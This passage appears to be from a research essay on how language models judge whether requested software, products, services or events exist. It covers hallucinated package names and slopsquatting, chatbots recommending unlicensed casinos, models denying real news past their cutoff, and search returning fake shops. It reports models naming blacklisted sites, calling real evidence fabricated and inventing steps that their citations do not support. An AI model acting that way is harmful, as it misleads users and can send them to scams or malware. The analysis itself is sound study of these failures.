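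Each request in the study used one of ten wordings. Models hallucinated on 64% of requests for an example for internal documentation and 63% of those that mentioned modernizing a service. The rate was 44% for requests that began as a quick question and 43% for those from someone learning the language. Requests that mentioned a deadline (52%) or an instruction from a tech lead (56%) fell in between. Pressure on the user therefore seems to matter less than whether the work sounds already approved.

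The documentation wording and the two question wordings differed by 21 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 34). Each request appeared in only one wording, so part of this difference could come from which requests got which wording, although the wordings ranked in the same order after an adjustment for request type.

Lewis's account of accommodation would predict this result. Someone who asks for a package's documentation assumes the package exists, whereas a learner's question leaves a little more room for the answer "there is no such thing". Dasu and colleagues point out that the result also suggests a higher risk for coding assistants that take their tasks from a company's issue tracker than for chatbots, because tickets describe routine work.

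### When attackers register invented names

An invented package name can do more harm than an invented menu. Anyone can publish on npm or PyPI, and an attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can publish malicious code under one of them. A developer who then runs the install command from a model's answer installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

The rates of 85% and more in the table apply when the user supplies the false name. Models produce false names on their own much less often. In April 2026, Churilov gave each of five models about 40,000 programming questions, then checked the packages they mentioned against the live registries that November. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were of nonexistent packages, and 2.2% to 3.4% of the answers contained at least one. In the 2024 study that Churilov replicated, nonexistent packages averaged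 5.2% of mentions for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

Churilov tested five models, four of them closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The fifth was nominally DeepSeek V3.2, the model that accepted every fictional npm package and Rust crate in the other study. Its rate of spontaneous invention in Churilov's study was 4.8%, in the same range as the closed models. A low rate of this kind is evidently a poor guide to what a model does when a user gives it a false name. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) reports a similar contrast in coding models that run on a user's own computer, which invented packages for 0 to 10% of routine requests and 40 to 73% of requests designed as bait.

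All five models in Churilov's study invented 104 of the same names. An attacker who registered one of those could reach customers of several AI companies at once, although the registries block some names. Such attacks seem rare so far. Of 2,282 invented names, someone registered 25 within about six months, and Churilov found a record of malware for one. Most of the other 24 went uninspected, and some may belong to researchers or to defenders who reserved the name. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, reports that attackers published nearly 800 malicious npm packages under plausible names in 48 hours and connects the campaign to AI hallucinations. Plausible names also fool people, so the campaign is weak evidence that attackers are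 exploiting models in particular.

A registry lookup would have shown that dotenv-vault-lite did not exist, but a lookup no longer helps once an attacker has registered a package under the invented name. It would also miss the 43% of hallucinations in Dasu and colleagues' study where the code could compile and run and the only false claim was in a comment, a name or the explanation. A lookup can reject a correct program if it searches PyPI for the imported name, because Python programmers install opencv-python but write "import cv2" in their code. Churilov's earlier versions contained this kind of mistake, and correcting it removed 26 names from the list that all five models had supposedly invented.

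### When "impossible" is only a conjecture

A universal compressor has been proved impossible, but many other claims about what programs cannot do are conjectures that most experts believe. In October 2026, AI systems overturned several of these conjectures.

The best known concerns 3-SAT, a standard puzzle in computer science. The puzzle gives a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables. Each condition names up to three variables and is met if at least one of them has the value the condition specifies for it. The task is to decide whether some assignment of values meets every condition. Trying all the combinations for n variables takes about 2^n steps, which is a 31-digit number for 100 variables. Cleverer methods reduce the exponent, but until October every known method took 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo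 and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that no method could do better.

OpenAI published an algorithm for 3-SAT that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the exponent in its running time is at most a constant times n·log log n/√(log n). Divided by n, this bound shrinks towards zero as n grows. For every c > 0, the algorithm therefore needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough, which contradicts the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later with a refutation by a Claude model. Both companies had computer-checked proofs.

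A model trained before that October could well have told a user that a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT was implausible, repeating the majority view of the field. Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch had written down his reasons for believing the hypothesis two years earlier, and published them in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He noted that many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, which "is not mathematical evidence", and that the rest was his opinion. He had believed two similar conjectures on much the same grounds. One was that no method could be substantially faster than n² steps at deciding whether three numbers in a list add up to zero. The other was that n³ steps was the limit for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Both were disproved in the same month. The Unique Games Conjecture, another of his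 favourites, turned out to be true, so he was right about one of the four.

Four conjectures that made the news are a poor sample of what experts believe. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI's system solved under 10% of the problems in the batch that included the Unique Games proof. Still, a long record of failed attempts mainly shows that something is hard for people to find, so a model should treat such a record as weaker support than a proof.

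The overturned conjectures were also nearly right for practical purposes. The new method for the three-number problem takes about n^1.9992 steps instead of n², which saves around 1% on a list of a million numbers, before counting any overhead. The 3-SAT result is even further from use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A user who asks how to speed up a scheduling program with the new algorithm is therefore asking about a real algorithm that would not make the program faster.

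A model should also be careful with claims that rested on the hypothesis. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that researchers could not be completely confident in a stronger version of the hypothesis but were unlikely to disprove it soon. That version was the reason for thinking that no program can compare two long texts for edits in much less than quadratic time. It was refuted along with the original, so the claim about comparing texts lost its support. The claim may still be true, since a false assumption can have true consequences. A model that learns of the refutation should therefore change its judgment from "impossible" to "unknown", not to "possible".

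Even a benchmark of impossible requests can blur this distinction. Dasu and colleagues list a 1.5-approximation for vertex cover as an absolute impossibility. Such a method would pick points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them, using at most one and a half times the smallest number possible. A program with unlimited time can do this by brute force. The claim that no fast program can do it depends on P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. Dasu and colleagues classify a fast 3-SAT solver as a relative impossibility, although whether one can exist depends on the same question.

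P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, where "quickly" means in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. The new 3-SAT algorithm is nowhere near that fast. P versus NP remains open, but Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart that researchers have seen as a "warmup" for it since the late 1970s.

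Theorems stay true, but they apply only under their stated conditions. Counting the distinct items in a stream exactly requires memory that grows with the number of items, while a good estimate requires very little. A compass and an unmarked ruler can't trisect every angle, but adding two marks to the ruler makes it possible. A model that applies a theorem without checking its conditions will object to requests that engineers routinely satisfy.

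A model that considers the conditions under which a technical limit holds can say outright that no lossless compressor shrinks every file. It can say only that nobody had found a fast 3-SAT solver by its knowledge cutoff and that most experts doubted one could exist.

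## Judging by law and markets

A model that knows little about individual banks can still doubt that any high-street bank opens accounts for customers who refuse to identify themselves, because doing so would put the bank's licence at risk. Knowledge of markets supports similar doubts. A phone company that sold unlimited satellite calls for a dollar a month would lose money on nearly every customer, and the offer would be widely known. These inferences are not proofs, since companies do break laws and sell at a loss, but a model can use them to judge services it has never heard of.

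### What a licensed provider may offer

How much the law helps a model judge whether a service exists depends on whom the user is asking about. A user who asks "Which high-street bank will open an account without ID?" is asking about licensed banks, which must all follow the rules on identifying customers. But the question "Will anyone hold my money without asking my name?" also covers unlicensed providers, and the answer is probably yes.

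The law can also make a capability more likely to exist. If someone in the European Union asks how to get a copy of their personal data from an obscure app, there is probably a way to do it, because EU law gives people a right to that copy. A model can say so without recognizing the app, although it would have to guess which menu to look in.

Online gambling services can be easy to find but unlawful to offer. *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) describes a test by Investigate Europe journalists, who published it in March 2026 with the Guardian and other partners. Over two weeks, reporters in ten European countries questioned the national-language versions of seven chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's Le Chat). Some prompts asked for casinos with good bonuses. Others asked for casinos that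 do not check age or identity, or that operate outside national self-exclusion schemes, which let people block their own access to all legal online gambling in a country.

In three quarters of the replies, the chatbots recommended gambling sites with no European licence. Peigné and Portocarrero do not give the number of replies or any counts per chatbot, so their results cannot support a ranking. But they say that Claude was the most likely to avoid naming unlicensed operators. When reporters asked for sites without identity checks or outside self-exclusion schemes, Grok, Meta AI and Gemini named unlicensed operators in every country. All seven chatbots did so for one such request about the UK.

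The casinos were real, so a check that covered only existence would have passed them, and a test for hallucination would have marked the answers correct. The chatbots needed to reason about the law, and for some of the prompts they could have done so without knowing anything about particular casinos. Self-exclusion schemes such as Britain's are mandatory for locally licensed firms, so any casino outside the scheme is operating without a local licence.

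A request for good bonuses and fast payouts is different because licensed casinos can meet it. To answer, the model has to know the legal status of each casino it names in the user's own country. When ChatGPT was given a request like this in Greece, it named ten casinos, and Investigate Europe found all ten on the Greek regulator's blacklist. OpenAI told the reporters that ChatGPT had refused to facilitate illicit behaviour and had offered lawful alternatives, which is hard to reconcile with that list. Some of the other replies showed hedged compliance on a question of legality. In France, Copilot listed ten casinos without identity checks and added that it did not encourage their use.

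Illegal sellers can even dominate a market when demand is high and they can operate from abroad. The market research firm Yield Sec, which Peigné and Portocarrero cite, estimates that illegal operators took more than €80 billion in 2024, or 71% of the EU's online gambling market. Paulo Dimas, who runs the Center for Responsible AI in Portugal, blames the models' training data. He says illegal operators publish enormous numbers of promotional pages, and models pick up the marketing language. If he is right, a model may have been trained on more text about unlicensed casinos than about licensed ones. The investigation did not test this explanation, and live web searches could have produced some of the recommendations.

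### Who would sell it, and who would know

Knowledge of markets helps a model guess who would sell a product, what it would cost and how many people would have heard of it. A new kind of medical sensor would probably come from a company that could afford clinical trials. Its price would have to cover the parts and the research. If millions of people wanted it, rivals would copy it and journalists would review it.

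The last of these guesses matters most for a plausibility check, because it determines how much a model should conclude from never having heard of something. Let p be the chance that the capability exists, judged from everything except the model's failure to recognize it. Let r be the chance that the model would know of the capability if it existed. If the capability exists, the model has not heard of it with probability 1 − r. If it does not exist, assume for now that the model cannot have heard of it, so that probability is 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

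P(exists | unheard of) = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

Suppose a model receives 200 requests about mass-market products, and half of the products are real (p = 0.5). If the model knows 95% of the real ones (r = 0.95), it fails to recognize 5 real products and all 100 nonexistent ones, so about 5% of the 105 unfamiliar products exist. Now suppose the requests are about niche local services, half of them real, and the model knows only 20% of the real ones (r = 0.2). It fails to recognize 80 real services and all 100 nonexistent ones, so about 44% of the 180 unfamiliar services exist.

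For other values of p, the table gives the chance that an unfamiliar capability exists. The last column covers anything launched after the model's knowledge cutoff.

| Chance before considering familiarity (p) | Mass-market product (r = 0.95) | Niche local service (r = 0.2) | Launched after the cutoff (r = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 8% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 44% | 50% |
| 87% | 25% | 84% | 87% |

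The bottom row uses Wang and colleagues' base rate of about 13%, which is only a rough guide to capability requests. If that rate applied to those requests, a model that denied the existence of every unfamiliar mass-market product would be wrong a quarter of the time, and one that denied the existence of every unfamiliar local service would be wrong more than four-fifths of the time.

### When the formula misleads

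The formula assumes that a model has no false memories, but rumours, advertisements and fiction in its training data can create them. Suppose a model would falsely remember a nonexistent mass-market product 30% of the time. With p = 0.5 and r = 0.95, the chance that an unfamiliar product exists rises only from 5% to 7%, while the chance that a familiar one exists falls from 100% to 76%. False memories therefore weaken the case for saying yes much more than the case for saying no.

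A recent launch matters more for unfamiliar products. If there is a 10% chance that an existing mass-market product launched after the cutoff, r drops from 0.95 to 0.855, and the chance that an unfamiliar one exists rises from 5% to 13%.

The value of p should reflect the fact that somebody asked, because people often ask about things they have seen or bought. It should not already include the model's sense that the name is strange, because that evidence would then count twice.

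The hardest part is choosing r, which depends on how much people have written about a product in the languages and places that the training data cover. A three-person software company, a savings cooperative in a poor country with little web presence, and a firm that opened last month would all have low values, however good their services are. If a model used the r of a mass-market product for them, it would give their unfamiliar services a 5% chance of existing when the right figure, at p = 0.5, might be 44% or higher. It would then tell many of their customers that a real service does not exist, a problem that large established companies would rarely have.

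This follows from the formula, but its size in practice depends on values of r that somebody would have to measure. Jung and Gonen's results for rare names, however, suggest that models may not adjust enough for obscurity.

### A glucose sensor in a smartwatch

A user who asks, "How do I calibrate the needle-free blood glucose sensor in my smartwatch?" assumes that the watch has such a sensor. Technical, market and legal knowledge can all help determine whether it does.

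Technical knowledge doesn't rule out a ring that estimates blood glucose continuously without piercing the skin, and China's medical regulator approved one in June 2026. According to the Beijing News (新京报) report *测血糖告别扎针，北京企业自主研发无创血糖仪获批上市* (2026), the ring shines near-infrared light into the finger and measures how the tissue absorbs and scatters it. Software then estimates the glucose level from those measurements. This is difficult because the noise from skin and body fluids is much stronger than the signal from glucose.

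林 (2026), in *国内首个“无创+连续监测”血糖仪正式获批*, a report for China's National Business Daily, gives the ring's average error in clinical trials as 9.2%, or about 9 milligrams per decilitre at a true level of 100. A manager at Lepu Medical, the manufacturer, said the error is around 5% for finger-prick meters and generally under 10% for sensors with a fine probe under the skin. The manager also said that patients measuring themselves at home tend to get larger errors than hospital staff do.

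To calibrate the ring, the user pricks a finger for blood samples before eating and two hours after a meal, then recalibrates once a month. "Needle-free" therefore describes daily use, and a model would be wrong to reject the question on the grounds that a needle-free sensor needs no finger-prick calibration.

Market knowledge gives strong reason to doubt that a major brand has put such a sensor in a watch. China alone has about 148 million people with diabetes, so the first big company to succeed would advertise heavily. Gonzales (2026), in *Samsung Galaxy Watch Blood Sugar Tracking*, reported in June that no current Galaxy Watch could measure glucose on its own, despite years of rumours. In November, Mehta (2026), in *After BP monitoring smartwatches, HUAWEI reveals its first continuous glucose monitor*, described a separate device whose readings also appear on Huawei's watches. Huawei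 would have had less reason to make a separate sensor if it had a watch that could measure glucose on its own.

Because of those rumours, a model will have been trained on a great deal of text about glucose-sensing watches, even though no such product exists. Its judgement should therefore depend on whether any of that text reported a launch. A user could also easily mistake a similar feature for glucose sensing. Washenko (2026), in *The Pixel Watch 5's blood pressure and insulin resistance trends*, reported in September that Google was adding insulin resistance trends to its watch. Insulin resistance concerns how the body responds to the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so a trend in it is not a glucose reading.

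Some obscure brands, however, claim that their watches and rings can measure blood glucose without piercing the skin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned consumers in *Do Not Use Smartwatches or Smart Rings to Measure Blood Glucose Levels* (2024) that dozens of companies were making such devices, and that they do not directly test blood glucose. The user may well own one, perhaps with a calibration screen in its app. Replying "Your watch has no such feature" could then be wrong about what the app shows, even though the watch cannot directly measure glucose.

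Price is another clue. Before Lepu, at least two Chinese companies had won approval for non-invasive meters, one in 2019 and one in 2024. 林 reports that one meter cost nearly 3,000 yuan and the other more than 4,000, and that neither sold in large numbers. A watch advertised as doing the same job for a small fraction of that price deserves suspicion.

### What the law adds, country by country

In that February 2024 warning, the FDA said it had not authorized, cleared or approved any smartwatch or smart ring to measure or estimate blood glucose on its own. The warning was still in place in February 2026, and no such authorization appears to have followed as of early December. The agency tends to publicize its authorizations of new kinds of glucose sensors. In August 2026, for example, the FDA (2026) announced the first wearable that continuously monitors both glucose and ketones, acids that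 can build up dangerously in people with diabetes. The first authorized glucose watch would probably get at least as much attention, so r should be high if it appeared before a model's cutoff.

It would be too strong, though, to tell an American user that no watch may lawfully show a glucose estimate. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance that the agency issued in January, says that it may treat some non-invasive glucose estimates as wellness features. The agency does not intend to check whether low-risk wellness products meet the requirements for medical devices, so such a feature could reach shops without its review. The conditions are strict:

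- The product must not pierce the skin or pose a safety risk that calls for specific regulation.
- It must not be for diagnosing, treating or managing a disease, or for replacing an authorized device.
- It must not prompt users to take specific medical action.
- If its numbers look like clinical ones, the manufacturer must have validated them.

A watch for deciding insulin doses would fail these conditions, but one that showed a healthy runner how meals affect glucose might pass. The FDA adds that coverage by this policy does not show that a product is safe or effective. *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, says the guidance somewhat expands the range of products that may qualify. The training data of a model with a 2025 cutoff would include the warning but not the newer guidance, and the model could easily misreport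 "not authorized" as "illegal".

The term "needle-free" also causes legal confusion. *Biolinq's color-coded glucose sensor patch nets FDA clearance* (Fierce Biotech) reports that the FDA has authorized a forearm patch that its maker calls needle-free, although tiny sensors sit in the topmost layers of the skin. HCPLive (2025) dates the announcement to 25 September 2025 and says the patch is for people with type 2 diabetes who do not depend on insulin. A model that told a user "the FDA has never authorized a needle-free glucose sensor" would therefore be objecting wrongly, at least in the company's sense of the term. It would make the opposite mistake if it took the patch as proof that a watch can do the same.

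The right answer has also changed over time. 林 reports that the FDA approved GlucoWatch, a wrist-worn glucose monitor, in 2002 and that sales stopped in 2007. The agency's 2024 statement about smartwatches evidently leaves out GlucoWatch. An American who asked in 2005 how to calibrate a glucose sensor on the wrist could have owned an approved one. In late 2026, a user in Beijing could be asking about the ring, while a user in Boston would have no authorized equivalent.

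For the user in Boston, the most plausible innocent explanation is that the watch displays readings from a separate authorized sensor. The FDA explicitly distinguishes apps that do this from the devices it warns about. The user would then follow the sensor's instructions for any calibration, not the watch's. If the watch is supposed to take the reading itself, general calibration steps would be dangerous because they would make the numbers look trustworthy. The FDA warns that a person who takes too much insulin because of a false reading can fall into a coma or die within hours.

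### General knowledge and unfamiliar claims

A model that reasons about the watch this way uses general knowledge to judge a product it may know nothing specific about. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) gives some evidence on how well that works. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, 240 false claims about events after GPT-4o-mini's October 2023 cutoff, all generated by another model, and 40 true claims about the same events. GPT-4o-mini took on the profiles of different American adults and rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7.

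Guo and colleagues also asked the model what knowledge it had to go on. It reported no reliable factual basis for 108 of the false claims and general knowledge of the topic for 122. The model rated true claims 1.27 points above false ones where it reported general knowledge, but only 0.28 points above where it reported no factual basis. General knowledge seems to help a model judge events it cannot have read about, which is encouraging for a plausibility check. But the false claims on familiar topics may have been easier to spot, and the knowledge a model reports may not be why it rates a claim low.

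Guo and colleagues then told the model about persuasion tactics common in misinformation and reminded it that such tactics do not prove a claim false. The gap for claims without a factual basis grew from 0.28 to 1.66 points. When Gemini 2.5 Flash got the list of tactics without the reminder, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its belief in false claims did not fall. Briefing a model on persuasion tactics would probably help less with capability requests, because somebody who wants to calibrate a watch is not trying to persuade anyone.

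The study does not separate legal or market knowledge from other knowledge of a topic. The casino investigation does not isolate legal reasoning, since a chatbot might have known the rules and recommended the sites anyway. Dasu and colleagues came closer to isolating reasoning about technical limits, because their matched controls changed the condition that made a request impossible. Researchers could test legal reasoning in a similar way by asking how to buy Lepu's ring for managing diabetes, once for a user in China and once for a user in the United States, so that the device and the physics stayed the same.

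## When the model's knowledge is out of date

General knowledge gives a model good reason to doubt a glucose-sensing watch, but it can also lead the model to deny something real that is newer than its training data. On 3 January 2026, US forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A few hours later, Wired asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity about the raid. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, Wired used the free default versions because those are what most people use.

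ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity replied that the question's premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records" and that any sensational claims the user had seen probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

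The two wrong answers look just like good answers to a false-premise question, because they name the assumption, reject it and explain where the user might have picked it up. The judgement behind them had some basis, since countries rarely capture each other's presidents. ChatGPT and Perplexity went wrong because they rejected the premise without looking up the news.

### Stale knowledge or a missed search

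Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for models with a knowledge cutoff (September 2024 for its version of ChatGPT). The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When its researchers put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the fault lay in how ChatGPT decides when to search.

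That conclusion rests on two answers given two days apart, and news coverage grew between them. But Claude and Gemini cannot have learned of the raid from their training data, so their correct answers on the first morning suggest that a search would already have found reports of it.

Searching takes time and money, so AI companies use automated systems to decide which questions get a search, a process called routing. The companies do not disclose how it works. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computing power on it. If other systems do the same, a question that sounds implausible may be less likely to get the search that would settle it.

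Google's Gemini 3 made a similar mistake when it could not search the web. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) describes a test that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, ran the day before the model's release in November 2025. Gemini 3 kept answering that the year was 2024. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of search results, and it called them fabricated. He had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once he turned it on, the model checked the headlines and accepted the date.

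A model that assumes the current year is the last year in its training data will usually be wrong, because companies release models months after the data end and people keep using them long after that. If a user showed such a model a screenshot of a newly launched menu, it might respond that the screenshot was fake. Some suspicion of screenshots is reasonable, because people do fake them, but the assumption about the date is much harder to defend.

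### How models behave past their cutoff

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week, and told them to write "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. An algorithm then looked for dates after which a model's answers suddenly got worse, to estimate when its training data end. The table shows five of the models.

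| Model | Cutoff according to the model | Cutoff according to its developer | Last measured drop | Declined to answer after that drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | July 2024 | January 2025 | June 2024 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | November 2023 | August 2024 | May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |
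| Gemma 3 4B | November 2023 | August 2024 | January 2024 | 13% |

A high rate in the last column partly reflects general caution. Claude Sonnet 4 also declined 47% of the questions about events between February 2023 and December 2024, though its training data should have covered at least part of that period.

All five models gave a knowledge cutoff between six months and nearly three years earlier than the one their developer gives. A model that is wrong about its cutoff cannot reliably tell whether a product is too new for it to know. A developer can get around this by stating the cutoff date in the model's instructions, as Anthropic does.

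These figures cover declining to answer, which is the right response to an unknown event, but not denials like ChatGPT's. Denials may have raised some scores. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked when the boxer George Foreman died, replies that he is still alive as of 2025. He died in March 2025, but the AI judge might give that reply a high mark because it sounds reasonable.

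*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) provides newer figures, though its five models also date from 2024 and 2025. Pathirage and Srijomkwan wrote 200 multiple-choice questions from news stories of 17 and 18 November 2025, and 200 more about widely known facts. Every question included the option "not enough information". Without search, the models chose it for 43% to 77% of the news questions and for almost none of the others. When the models answered a news question, they were right 69% to 79% of the time, so they could evidently often guess from the options, which a model doesn't have when someone asks where to find a menu.

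### The case for looking things up

People who want models to look things up instead of judging can point to the Maduro case. The Tow Center notes that AI companies advertise live search as a way to overcome the knowledge cutoff. It argues that failing to use live search on a simple question about current events is "a product defect" that users should not have to anticipate.

The argument also applies to product features, because a model cannot recognize one that appeared after its cutoff. Search helps with claims in general, too. *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found that live retrieval significantly improved models' fact-checking.

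Looking something up still takes judgement. The model has to decide whether to search, choose a source and interpret the result, even if the search finds nothing.

### Deciding to search

Models differ widely in how often they search the web. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts from real users to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14% of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 58%, Grok-4.3 for 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%.

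Instructions explain only part of the difference in how often models search. When Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478, still more than three times GPT-5.3-chat's 140.

More searching did not always give better answers. On the prompts GPT-5.3-chat chose to search for, an AI judge rated the model's factual accuracy at 3.50 out of 5 with search and 2.81 without. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched for nearly everything, the ratings were 3.29 with search and 3.41 without. The judge's ratings were fairly rough and were within one point of human ratings only 67% to 77% of the time.

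Pathirage and Srijomkwan also ran their questions with search available. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast used search on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the general ones, which is close to ideal. Mistral Small used it on 20% of the news questions, although its instructions were to search for current information and obscure facts. It was right 38 of the 39 times it searched. On most of the news questions where it didn't search, it chose "not enough information" when it could have looked up the answer.

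Even the two best models relied partly on wording when deciding whether to search. If a news question contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", they searched 98% to 99% of the time. Without one, GPT-5 mini searched 82% of the time and Grok 4 Fast 77%. Capability requests seldom contain such a cue. "How do I import ASCII tab into Soundslice?" has none, yet the right answer changed in 2025. It would be safer to treat any question about what a named product can do as time-sensitive, even without a date.

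### Choosing a source

A general web search may not turn up the best source. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube dominated ChatGPT's and Grok's search results, and that neither site appeared in Claude's. A forum post about a feature may be old or mistaken, and for many capabilities a more authoritative source exists. For investment firms, for example, National Trading Standards' *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers* recommends Firm Checker, a free tool from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority.

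| Request about | Where to look | If there is no entry | If there is an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software package | The registry, such as npm or PyPI | Nobody has published it there under that name | The package may be malicious |
| An investment firm | The regulator's register | The firm probably lacks authorization in that country, but may operate anyway | Someone may be impersonating the firm |
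| A software feature | The maker's documentation | The feature may be new or have another name | It may need a paid plan or a later version |
| A local event | The organizer's announcements | The event may still be on | The page may describe an earlier year |

### Reading an empty result

The earlier formula for unfamiliar products also works for empty searches, if r stands for the chance that the search would find the capability if it existed. Suppose the capability has an even chance of existing before the search. If a package registry would show 99% of real packages, an empty result leaves a 1% chance that the package exists. If a company's documentation covers 80% of its features, the chance is 17%. If a web search would find only 40% of niche local services, it is 38%. These values of r are illustrative, but they show why an empty registry search can justify saying "there is no such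 package", while an empty web search justifies only "I could not find that service".

Models don't always draw the right conclusion when a search fails to find something. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without search on false-premise questions, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?", and on similar questions that do have answers. Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 51% to 65%, but lowered the rate at which models correctly declined to answer the false-premise questions from 70% to 61%.

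Most of the models were harmed less than the average. One small model, Hermes 3 3B, fell from 83% to 34% and accounts for over half of the total drop. The other eight fell from 68% to 64% on average, and two of them improved.

Part of the problem is that only 13% to 22% of the documents that searches returned for unanswerable questions gave any sign that the question had no answer. Models declined to answer at least 89% of the time when all the evidence suggested there was no answer, but at most 20% of the time when all of it seemed to support one. The two groups contained different questions, so the documents may not explain the whole gap.

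Xie and colleagues also added documents that said a question had no answer. The rate at which models correctly declined to answer rose by less than four percentage points, perhaps because the new documents ranked too low in the results. A company that publishes a page listing features its product lacks may therefore benefit little unless models consult that page directly.

### When a search finds the wrong thing

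A web page can look official without belonging to a legitimate service. Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer, went into administration, a form of insolvency, in January 2026, and its rival Next absorbed it. In Futurism's *ChatGPT caught recommending scam products*, Anna Jones of Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, explained that the brand no longer had an official website but customers were probably still looking for one.

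Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* reports that Ask Silver asked ChatGPT for popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags. The reply listed products and prices with links to sources, and some of the links led to fraudulent copies of the retailer's site. According to National Trading Standards, such sites take payment for goods that never arrive, and AI recommendations bring them hundreds of visitors a day.

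National Trading Standards says criminals are "poisoning" AI models and cites research on planting malicious documents in training data. Live search seems a more likely explanation, because the fake shops appeared as linked sources and there was no official site to compete with them. If so, cleaning up the training data would not fix the problem.

Outdated knowledge could make a model more likely to trust a fake shop. A model that learned about Russell & Bromley before 2026 would expect the brand to have an online shop, and a convincing copy would match that expectation. A link from Next's website would be much better evidence that the shop is genuine than anything on the shop's pages.

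A search can also return outdated pages. In September 2026, more than ten coaches brought hundreds of people to Jurilovca, a village in eastern Romania, for a fish soup festival that nobody had organized that year. Tescan (2026), in *Sute de oameni au ajuns în Jurilovca pentru un festival*, reports that the mayor asked ChatGPT and was told the festival was on that weekend. Other AI systems also said it was on, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania*.

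Pages about past festivals stay online, and a village that skips a year may not announce it. A model should therefore look for an announcement that names the current year. Organizers want visitors, so if no such announcement exists a few days before the supposed date, the festival probably isn't happening.

A model can find the right page and still give an answer that doesn't come from it. Amani and colleagues could not trace at least 15% to 20% of the claims in search-based answers to any page the search had returned. In ChatGPT's answers, these claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. A model could confirm from a help page that a feature exists and then invent the steps for using it.

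### Rare products and systems without search

Small providers are at a disadvantage in search as well as in training data. On average, ChatGPT's searches returned about 14 pages per query and DeepSeek's about 5. Ten websites supplied 21% of ChatGPT's results and 32% of Grok's. Such short lists could easily omit a three-person company's help page, and the model would then be unable to tell the company's real feature from an invented one.

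A model may be unable to search because a developer gave it no search tool or a company runs it on a closed network. It can still judge a request for a universal compressor, because the mathematics does not go out of date. If a user asks about an unfamiliar setting in a program that gets monthly updates, the model can tell the user how far its knowledge goes and point to the program's release notes.

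## When to object, and what to say

A model often has to answer while unsure whether a capability exists. It may have no search tool, or its search may have been inconclusive. Objecting may turn a guitarist away from a tab importer that works, while giving instructions may send them looking for a menu that doesn't exist. A simple rule shows which risk is better to take.

### The objection threshold

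Let q be the chance that the capability does not exist, W the cost of a wrongful objection and M the cost of a missed one. Suppose for now that correct answers cost nothing. An objection is wrong with probability 1 − q, so its expected cost is (1 − q)W. Instructions are wrong with probability q, so their expected cost is qM. Objecting is cheaper when (1 − q)W < qM, which rearranges to:

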